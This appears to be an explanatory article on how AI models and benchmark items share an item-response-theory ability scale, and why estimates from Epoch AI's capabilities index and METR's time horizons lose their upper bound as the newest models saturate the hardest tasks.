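# Extending AI ability scales above the hardest calibrated benchmark items

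## How AI models and benchmark items are placed on one scale

An ability scale for AI models places models and test items on the same numerical axis. A model's position is its ability, and an item's position is its difficulty. A model usually passes items well below its position and fails items well above it. Developers and outside evaluators use these scales to compare a new model with its predecessors and to track progress over longer periods than any single test can cover.

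When a new model passes almost every item of known difficulty, an evaluator can tell that it is better than the last model but not by how much. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, ran into this problem in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI reported that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours on a scale measured in hours of human work. An interval that wide is hard to interpret without knowing how the scale's numbers are derived.

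### Item response theory

A raw percentage score depends on both the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. A student who scores 60% on a difficult paper may well know more than one who scores 80% on an easy paper. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate the two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as a body of techniques for jointly estimating respondents' ability and items' difficulty from how each respondent did on each item. An item is one scored unit of a test, such as a question, a programming task or, in some statistical models, a whole benchmark (a standard set of problems on which developers compare AI models).

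The theory assumes that the chance p of passing an item depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability, C, and the item's difficulty, D. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the relation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = C − D

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, and its unit is the logit. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. A test-taker one logit above the item has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. The chance is 88% at two logits above, 95% at three, and 27% at one logit below. Solving for p gives the logistic curve, p = σ(C − D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

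The Rasch model gives every item a curve of the same shape, which real items often violate. Some separate weaker from stronger test-takers sharply. Others, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or luck plays a part, separate them only gradually. The two-parameter model therefore adds a slope α for each item:

p = σ(α(C − D))

A test-taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 88% of the time if the item's slope is 2, and 62% of the time if the slope is 0.5.

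Abilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded results. It estimates abilities and difficulties together, since an item counts as hard when only able models pass it, and a model counts as able when it passes hard items.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its equation is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in the place of a single question:

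score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the fraction of the benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. C is the model's ability, which Epoch AI reports as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model scores 50%, and α is the benchmark's slope. Because a benchmark pools many questions, its slope reflects how widely they vary in difficulty. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions produces a shallow curve.

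Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the gap C − D is 4.6 on both benchmarks. The model's expected score is σ(0.21 × 4.6) ≈ 72% on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6) ≈ 59% on WeirdML. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

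In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECIs for two more recent OpenAI models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The equation gives them expected ARC-AGI scores of 98.7% and 97.0%. The four-point difference in ability changes the expected score by less than two percentage points here, compared with about twenty near the middle of the curve. A few badly worded puzzles could hide a difference that small.

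Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that link their benchmarks. These links matter because the paper's data set has only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible pairings. Suppose an old model scores 27% on benchmark X and a middle model scores 50%. If both benchmarks in this example have a slope of 1, the old model lies one logit below the middle one. The middle model also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, Y, where a new model scores 50%. The new model therefore lies one logit above the middle model and two above the old one. The fit also predicts that the new model would score about 73% on X and the old one about 12% on Y, though nobody has collected those results. The comparison depends on the middle model. If it is unusually good at the kind of problem in Y, the fit underestimates Y's difficulty and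 places the new model too low.

**Zero and unit.** Ability and difficulty enter the equation only as the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The data determine how far apart two models are relative to other gaps on the scale, but somebody has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For its public index, the ECI, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI explains that an ECI value means nothing by itself and that only comparisons between models are informative.

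According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index is currently fitted to 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models released since 2023. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, and it also corrects for known faults in benchmarks. For example, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, contained errors, so Epoch AI rescales those scores so that the highest attainable result counts as 1. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example from different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI uses the best one.

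The paper fitted the curves by least squares. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and it reports the mean with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. This rule is a sensible guard against noise, but it can exclude models at the top of the scale, because a model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would receive no ECI.

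Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks as items because they wanted broad coverage and many benchmarks have no published question-level results. They concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding any data.

A larger simplification is using a single number for a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude models did better than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Lee's breakdown shows the same pattern among newer models. GPT-6 Astra leads the general index, but on software engineering benchmarks alone it scores 164, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number still accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is good enough for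 broad comparisons over years, but it is much weaker support for ranking two models a couple of points apart.

### METR's time horizon

METR used a different method to produce the same kind of curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not describe how long the model itself works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

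The equation, in the notation of METR (2026), is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human working time of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. Set beside the ECI equation, log h plays the part of ability and log t the part of difficulty. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. On an eight-hour task its expected success rate is about 30%. The tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time are much shorter, about 12 minutes.

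Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon uses task difficulties measured by timing people before any AI model attempts the task, so the fit only has to estimate h and β. METR also assigns the slope to the AI model instead of the item, which lets it fit each model's curve separately. A new model's result therefore doesn't change earlier horizons, whereas a new benchmark or model can shift every ECI value slightly. Nguyen and Fithian see a trade-off between the two scales. The time horizon is easy to interpret because its unit is familiar, but it needs a human time for every task. The ECI can include almost any benchmark, though the number it yields is abstract.

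Those times are expensive to collect and fairly rough. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until spring 2026 had an expert's estimate instead because no valid measurement existed.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI model. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, nearly all of those tasks would have shown mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian separately estimated how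 difficult each task is for AI models and plotted this against human time on a logarithmic scale. The plot was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

The two scales nevertheless agree well on which models are better and by roughly how much. When Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with the logarithm of METR's horizons, one accounted for 85% of the variation in the other.

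### How quickly benchmarks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the models of interest score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. At this flat upper end of the benchmark's curve, a wide range of abilities produces nearly the same score. Joining many benchmarks on one axis postpones the problem, since harder benchmarks can still separate models that have saturated the easier ones, but people have to keep making harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

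METR's suite is an example of how this affects a scale built from tasks. In March 2026 it contained no tasks longer than 30 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

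The best models now also score near the maximum on the ECI's hardest benchmarks. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the most difficult ones, including FrontierMath's top tier, were still well beyond the best models. OpenAI has since reported, in *GPT-6 Astra*, 98% on a revised version of that tier and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test also included in the index.

An AI model scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark came out in March 2026. The benchmark puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. Under the scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent that finishes a level in 100 actions where a strong human player needed 10 earns 1% for that level. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September, reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that runs the model and passes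 its notes from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between steps.

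## Why the estimate loses its upper limit when a model passes nearly everything

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate ability, picks the ability value that makes the recorded passes and failures most probable. When a model has passed every item, no such value exists, because a higher ability always makes that record slightly more probable.

### The infinite estimate

Suppose that the items are calibrated, meaning that earlier results have already fixed their difficulties, so that only the new model's ability C is unknown. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, writes the logarithm of the likelihood as a sum over the items:

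ln L(C) = Σ [u ln p + (1 − u) ln(1 − p)]

Here u is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed, and p is the chance of passing at ability C. Under the Rasch model the derivative is simple:

d ln L / dC = Σ (u − p)

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ability C is the number of items the model passed minus the number that a model of ability C would pass on average. The likelihood peaks where the two numbers are equal. If the model passed every item, they are never equal, because the probability p of passing an item is below 1 at every finite ability. The derivative is then Σ (1 − p), which is positive everywhere, so the likelihood keeps rising as C increases. The two-parameter model multiplies each term by the item's slope, but the derivative is still positive as long as the slopes are.

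Briggs shows this with the answers of 1,500 students to 31 items from a Colorado mathematics test. The software returned "Inf" for the two students with perfect scores and "-Inf" for the one student who got everything wrong. The psychometrician Benjamin Wright thought the sensible response to a perfect score was to "give harder items". His *Bayes' Answer to Perfection* (1986) also discusses what to do when no harder items are available.

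### A test of 20 items

For example, a Rasch test might have 20 items, four at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits. A model with an ability of 2.9 logits has a 71% chance of passing each of the hardest items, rising to 87%, 95%, 98% and 99% as the items get easier. These chances add up to 18 expected passes over the 20 items, so a model that passes 18 gets an estimate of 2.9, whichever two it fails.

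A model that passes 19 of the 20 items has an estimated ability of 3.7, while a model that passes all 20 has an infinite estimate because the expected number of failures is above zero at any finite ability. Near the ceiling, the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Reducing the expected number from two to one takes 0.8 logits of additional ability, and reducing it from one to a half takes a little less.

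If the answer key is wrong for even one of the 20 items, every sufficiently able model will score 19 and get an estimate of 3.7, whatever its real ability. A finite estimate near the ceiling is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has reached its limit.

A perfect record still rules out low abilities. At an ability of 2, the chance of passing all 20 items is 0.8%. At 2.6, the chances of passing an item of each of the five kinds are 99.0%, 97.3%, 93.1%, 83.2% and 64.6%. There are four items of each kind, so the chance of passing all 20 is the product of the fourth powers of these figures, or 5.4%. That chance falls to 5% at an ability of 2.57, so an evaluator can reject abilities below about 2.6 at the 5% level. The evaluator cannot reject any higher ability, because the chance of a perfect score keeps rising, from 44% at an ability of 4 to 89% at 6 and 98.5% at 8. Models at 6 and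 8 would produce this record almost equally often, although the second has more than seven times the odds of passing any given item.

The 5% is a convention. Wright later listed several ways of assigning a number to a perfect score in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (1998). One uses the ability at which a perfect score has a 50% chance, which is about 4.2 in this example. That convention is also reasonable, but readers will take 4.2 for a measurement if an evaluator reports it without explaining it.

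Adding more items of the same kind raises the lower bound on ability but still sets no upper limit. With 200 items spread over the same five difficulties, a perfect record would rule out abilities below about 5.0. That lower bound depends on the curve keeping its assumed shape three logits above the hardest item, where evaluators have rarely checked it.

So far the item difficulties were known. When the software has to estimate them together with the abilities, perfect records can also leave items without a finite difficulty. Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch models, leaves out test-takers with perfect or zero scores and items that everyone passed or failed, because none of them has a finite position (*Extreme scores*, Winsteps manual). Removing them can create new perfect or zero scores among the rest. Suppose an old model passes only the easiest of three items, a middle model passes the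 two easiest and a new model passes all three. The program drops the new model and the easiest item. Both remaining models failed the hardest item, and the old model failed both remaining items, so the program drops that item and the old model too. The middle model has now passed the only item left, so the program drops both. Real data are rarely this neatly ordered, but the newest model is often the only one to have passed the hardest items, and without it those items have no finite difficulty.

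### How information runs out

The width of an ability estimate depends on how much the items reveal near that ability. Statisticians call this the information, and for a Rasch test it is

I(C) = Σ p(1 − p)

The standard error of the estimate is about 1/√I(C). An item contributes less to I(C) the more predictable its result is. It contributes the most, 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing it, 0.105 when the model's ability is two logits above the item's difficulty, and 0.018 at four logits.

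At an ability of 0, in the middle of the 20-item test, the information totals 3.4 and the standard error is 0.54. At an ability of 4, the information is 0.71 and the standard error is 1.2. At 6, the information is 0.11 and the standard error is 3.0. Reducing the standard error at 6 to 0.5 would take about 230 items of difficulty 2, or 16 items of difficulty 6.

In the two-parameter model, an item contributes α²p(1 − p) to the Fisher information about a model's ability, where α is the item's slope and p is the model's probability of passing it. When the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, an item with a slope of 2 contributes four times as much as one with a slope of 1, but it contributes less once the model is two units above both. Items with steep slopes are therefore the most useful near the model's ability, but among the first to become useless as the model moves above them.

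Benchmarks for language models behave in the same way. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that items in HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, provide the most information when their difficulty is close to the model's ability. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted a more elaborate curve to the results of 12 models on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The share of items with information below 0.0001 was 21% at the 25th percentile of ability and 88% at the ability of the strongest model.

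Mandujano Reyes also reports that the 88% falls to 6.5% when the calculation allows for uncertainty about each item's difficulty. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an item just above the threshold carries only 1/2,500 of the information of a Rasch item at the model's own level, and averaging over that uncertainty adds no new results. The paper also finds that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were confidently distinguishable. This seems doubtful given the large number of items and the range of estimated abilities, from −7.4 to 6.8. The approximation used probably makes the intervals too wide.

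### Why symmetric errors mislead

Software usually reports an ability estimate with a standard error, and readers form a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors in each direction. This works when the likelihood curve is roughly symmetric around its peak, as it is in the 20-item test for a model that passes half the items. For a model that passes every item, the curve has no peak, so the reported values depend on where the software stops searching. If it stops at 6, it reports an estimate of 6 with a standard error of about 3. If it stops at 10, it reports 10 with a standard error of about 22. The 95% interval around the estimate of 6 would extend down to 0.15, an ability at which a model would pass all 20 items about once in 20 million attempts.

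A likelihood interval avoids this by looking at the curve itself. It contains every ability whose log-likelihood lies within a fixed distance of the maximum. Paaßen, Göpfert and Pinkwart, in *Faster Confidence Intervals for Item Response Theory via an Approximate Likelihood Profile*, take the distance from the chi-squared distribution, and for a 95% interval it is 1.92. If the item difficulties are also uncertain, the software refits them at each ability it tries. For the 20-item test, with known difficulties, the two methods give these results:

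| Items passed | Estimate | Standard error | Symmetric 95% interval | Likelihood interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | −1.1 to 1.1 | −1.1 to 1.1 |
| 18 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 1.3 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 4.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 1.06 | 1.6 to 5.8 | 2.0 to 6.6 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | none | 3.1 upwards |

With 19 passes, the likelihood interval extends 2.9 logits above the estimate and 1.7 below it. With 20 passes, the interval has a lower end but no upper end, which is accurate because the results don't rule out any higher ability.

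The 3.1 in the last row is higher than the 2.6 calculated above because it uses the distance of 1.92, which relies on an approximation that assumes the curve has a peak. The 2.6 is safer. A model with an ability of 2.8 would pass all 20 items 8.6% of the time, so there's no good reason to exclude it at the 5% level.

Standard errors near the ceiling can also make stronger evidence look weaker. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model is better than a reference model at 0 by dividing the estimate by its standard error (a Wald test). The result falls from 3.64 with 18 passes to 3.51 with 19, because the standard error grows faster than the estimate. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, traces this reversal to a 1977 paper by Hauck and Donner. They compared two groups of 100 trials, the first of which had 25 successes. Once the second group had more than 91 successes,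 every further success lowered the Wald statistic.

Yee shows that the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the likelihood at the reference value with the highest likelihood at any value, does not have this fault in their example. In the 20-item test, its statistic rises from 20.5 to 27.0 to 36.6 as the model passes 18, 19 and then 20 items. An evaluator can therefore still show that a model beats an older one, even when it passes every item and its estimated ability has no upper limit.

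Symmetric intervals are inaccurate on short tests, but studies differ on whether they contain the true ability too often or too rarely. Doebler, Doebler and Holling (2013), in *Optimal and Most Exact Confidence Intervals for Person Parameters*, found that they often contain it too rarely. In simulations by Paaßen and colleagues with 10 or 20 items, nominal 95% symmetric intervals contained it 98% to 100% of the time, while likelihood intervals came closer to the target at 92% to 95%. These percentages are a poor guide to what happens at the ceiling, because Paaßen and colleagues drew most of their simulated students from the middle of the scale and their fit also pulled the estimates towards zero.

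### The same effect with whole benchmarks

On the ECI, where each result is a percentage instead of a pass or a failure, the upper limit disappears more gradually. If a typical score s is off by an amount e, the resulting error in the model's ability is roughly

error in C ≈ e / (α s(1 − s))

The uncertainty in an ability estimate is roughly the error in the benchmark score divided by the steepness of the benchmark's curve at that score. In a toy calculation for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, using Epoch AI's public code and data, a model that scores 50% gets an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a model that scores 95% gets 176 ± 4. These figures correspond to a slope parameter of about 0.20 and a typical score error of nearly four percentage points. One percentage point is worth about 0.2 ECI points in the middle of the curve and about 1 point at a score of 95%.

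The symmetric ± 4 oversimplifies the uncertainty. If the true score could be four percentage points above or below 95%, the matching abilities range from about 173 to 183, which extends further above the estimate than below it. At an observed score of 98%, the same margin would put the upper end of the score range above 100%, and no ability on the curve corresponds to a score that high.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised version of this tier. If the revision had left the curve unchanged, that result alone would place the model near 181, about 15 points above its estimate of 166 from all its benchmarks combined. We can't tell from the score whether the model is unusually good at mathematics or the flat end of the curve turned a few extra correct answers into a large gap.

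The toy calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere on the curve, but they are less noisy in the tails. Near the top, they have less room to vary because they can't exceed 100%. If a benchmark consisted of n independent, equally difficult questions, a score of s would have a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is less than half as large at 95% as at 50%. With this noise, the error at 95% would be about ± 1.7 instead of ± 4, but it would still grow without limit as the score approached 100%.

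The smaller figure is probably too optimistic, because chance is only one source of error. Developers run their models with different software and different amounts of thinking time, and the resulting variation may not shrink near the top. Faulty questions also lower the best attainable score, which matters more for models near the top. If 2% of the questions were unanswerable, correcting for them would raise the estimate for a model at 95% by about 2.5 ECI points, compared with 0.2 points for a model at 50%.

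Ho and colleagues' least-squares fit has the same weakness. For a model that scores 100%, raising the predicted score from 99% to 99.9% takes about 11 ECI points on this curve but reduces the squared error by less than 0.0001. The estimate stays finite only because the fit includes a small penalty on large values, or because the model has lower scores elsewhere. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero.

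### Checks before fitting

An evaluator who has the item results and a rough idea of the model's ability can spot most of these problems before fitting anything. The most useful check is to count the items the model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. Under the Rasch model, such items lie within 1.4 logits of the model's ability, and each contributes at least 0.16 to the information. With 25 such items the standard error is at most 0.5, and with six it is at most about 1. In the 20-item test, a model at 2.9 has four such items and a model at 3.7 has none. The total number of items is a poor substitute for this count. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that although METR has 228 tasks, the confidence interval depends mostly on those at durations where a model succeeds about half the time.

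Measuring pass rates requires repeated attempts. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that with accurate pass rates they could calibrate the questions from as few as two test-takers, 30 to 60 times fewer than with a single pass-or-fail result per question. But the simulated pass rates had a typical error of one percentage point, and reaching that precision takes about 2,500 attempts on a question that a model passes half the time. This is feasible for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

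When each model attempts each item only once, an evaluator can only count the items that the best models all passed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats an item as saturated when the three strongest reference models all pass it on the first attempt, and repeats its analysis with stricter rules that require up to eight models to pass. The stricter rules are a useful precaution because three models that each have a 70% chance on an item will all pass it about a third of the time, and such an item is still informative.

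Counting the items harder than the model's provisional estimate also helps, because failures on those items hold the estimate down. The Decoder reported that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was in the range of 16 hours or more, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Adding long tasks helps. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

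For whole benchmarks, the spread among the leading models serves a similar purpose. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) adds a second condition, that the scores are close to the highest level observed. Without it, a benchmark on which the leading models all score about 40% would seem saturated, although they still have room to improve. *SimGuide* (2026), which compares ways of informing AI agents about a user's preferences, recommends reporting the number of perfect scores beside the average. Its benchmark distinguished all five pairs of methods it compared when the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, but only two when it ran on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, where four of the six methods had perfect scores on most tasks.

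Finally, an evaluator can drop one item at a time and see how far the estimate moves. In the 20-item test, if a model failed two of the hardest items, dropping one of them raises its estimate from 2.9 to 3.5. For a model with 19 passes, dropping one of the easiest items barely changes the estimate, but dropping the single failed item makes it infinite.

Bootstrapping, which METR (2026) uses for its error bars, has the same weakness. It refits the curve to many random resamples of the tasks. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, about 36% of resamples would leave out the failed task and give an infinite estimate, and if it passes all 20, every resample would. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR corrected a mistake in the penalty term of its fit in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

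## Estimating and reporting a model that is at the ceiling

When a model passes every item, an evaluator can either report an infinite ability estimate or add an assumption that makes the estimate finite. Psychometricians have several standard methods for making it finite, which give very different estimates from the same results.

### What each estimator assumes

Plain maximum likelihood adds the fewest assumptions to the data. It takes the item difficulties and the shape of the curve as given and treats results on different items as independent, but it uses no prior on ability. If a model answers every item correctly, its estimated ability is infinite, which is awkward to plot but unlikely to mislead anyone.

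Maximum likelihood estimates lie, on average, a little too far from the middle of the test. In 1989, the psychometrician Thomas Warm proposed a correction called weighted likelihood, which removes most of this bias. In the Rasch model, it multiplies the likelihood by √I(C), the square root of the information at ability C. Information falls towards zero far above the items, so the product has a peak even when the likelihood alone has none.

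For a perfect record on the 20-item test, the peak is at 4.6. A model of that ability would fail 0.45 items on average, so Warm's method in effect treats 20 passes as 19.55. Nothing in the record supports that particular fraction. If the test had 200 items of the same five difficulties and the model passed them all, the estimate would rise to 6.8, although the extra items are no harder. The correction works well when a test's difficulty suits the test-taker, but at the ceiling the estimate it gives is a convention, much like Wright's.

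A Bayesian evaluator instead multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities seemed plausible beforehand. With a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of s, the most probable ability satisfies

Σ (u − p) = C / s²

For a perfect record, the left side is the number of items that a model of ability C would fail on average. If s is 1, the two sides are equal at an ability of about 2.6. A model of that ability would fail 2.6 of the 20 items on average, but this model failed none. If s is 2, the estimate is 3.8. The table compares the estimators on three records.

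| Items passed | Maximum likelihood | Warm's method | Prior with s = 1 | Prior with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | infinite | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

With 18 passes, the four estimates lie within one logit of each other, but with 20 passes, the estimate depends more on the choice of estimator than on the model's responses.

For the perfect record, the central 95% Bayesian interval runs from 1.5 to 3.9 with the narrow prior and from 2.3 to 6.3 with the wide one. Both upper ends come entirely from the prior, even though the intervals look ordinary. The narrow prior also pulls the lower end down to 1.5, an ability at which a model would pass all 20 items less than once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees such a conflict between prior and record should widen the prior.

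### Penalties and trend-based priors

Many fitting programs contain a prior that isn't labelled as one. For example, a penalty that grows with the square of the ability has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. In the original code for the ECI, Ho and colleagues started every ability at 0 and minimised the squared errors plus a quadratic penalty with a default strength of 0.1. The penalty hardly changes the estimated ability of a model that scores near the middle of several benchmarks' curves, because those scores constrain the estimate tightly. Scores at the ceiling constrain it much less, so the penalty lowers the estimates for the newest models the most.

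Epoch AI now fits the public index with a Bayesian method, which requires a prior for each model's ability. The prior makes little difference for most models. But to judge the published value for a model with scores in the high nineties, a reader needs either the prior's centre and spread or a second value calculated with a wider prior.

A penalty can raise the estimate instead of lowering it. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistaken penalty on the slope of each model's curve. METR explains that the old fit maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus the square of the slope β, which made every curve slightly too flat. If a strong model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's estimated horizon is too long. The same penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models. METR now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000, so the penalty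 has no practical effect.

Using a forecast from earlier models as the prior makes the estimate useless for testing that forecast. On the 20-item test, a perfect record barely moves the estimate away from the forecast. With a standard deviation of 1, a prior centred on 5 gives an estimate of 5.2, and a prior centred on 7 gives 7.0. This kind of prior does use real information, and it may be the right choice for someone who only wants a best guess about one model.

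The same thing can happen with a finite estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the longest time horizon that METR had measured by mid-January 2026 at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of seven months, a trend line through Opus 4.5 would have predicted about 6.4 hours for the new model. METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours. Suppose an evaluator had given the forecast a standard error of 0.4 doublings and the measurement one of 0.6, roughly what the lower half of METR's interval implies. Combining the two would give 7.8 hours. This would remove more than two-thirds of the jump above the trend, and a chart of such estimates would make progress look steady.

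METR faced this problem in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. In a summary of its pre-release tests, METR (2026) reports that it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and did not find an upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but without an upper bound they are also consistent with an advance well above the trend. METR's other evidence is more informative here. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic also supplied a small amount of information that supported METR's view.

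### METR's record for three Claude models

METR's published figures for three successive Claude models show how the uncertainty interval changes as models approach the top of the scale. METR measured the first model on its original 170-task suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), and the other two on Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the 228-task suite that replaced TH1 in January 2026.

| Model | Published | Suite and fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
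|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

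METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longer tasks in TH1.1 considerably narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. But in a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

All five intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, even when measured as ratios rather than hours. For Opus 4.6, the corrected upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. The suite has plenty of tasks between one and eight hours long, which keep the fitted curve from falling too early and make the lower end fairly firm. Few tasks are longer than the estimate. When METR's bootstrap leaves out some of the long tasks that the model failed, the refitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite.

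The estimate itself is fragile for the same reason. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable because so few of its tasks take that long. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task and depends on how the fitted curve continues where there are no results. The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

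In the table, Mythos Preview has the highest estimate, but the upper end of its interval is lower than that of Opus 4.6, at 55 hours against 66. This doesn't show that the stronger model has the lower limit, because at this end of the suite the upper end depends on a few failures and on the fitted slope. For Opus 4.6, it moved by a third when METR corrected a penalty. The lower ends, 5.3 and 8.5 hours, are based on far more tasks.

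Models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks raises all their horizons together. METR noted in January 2026 that the error bars for comparisons between models are therefore a bit smaller than the separate intervals imply, but that differences of 10% or 20% between leading models still mean little. To show that a new model beats an old one, an evaluator should use the same resampled tasks for both models and report an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

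### How modelling choices move the estimate

The bootstrap intervals show how the estimates would vary with different tasks, but not with a different curve. To test the effect of the curve, METR refitted its data in about ten other ways in March 2026, concentrating on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the suite's ceiling.

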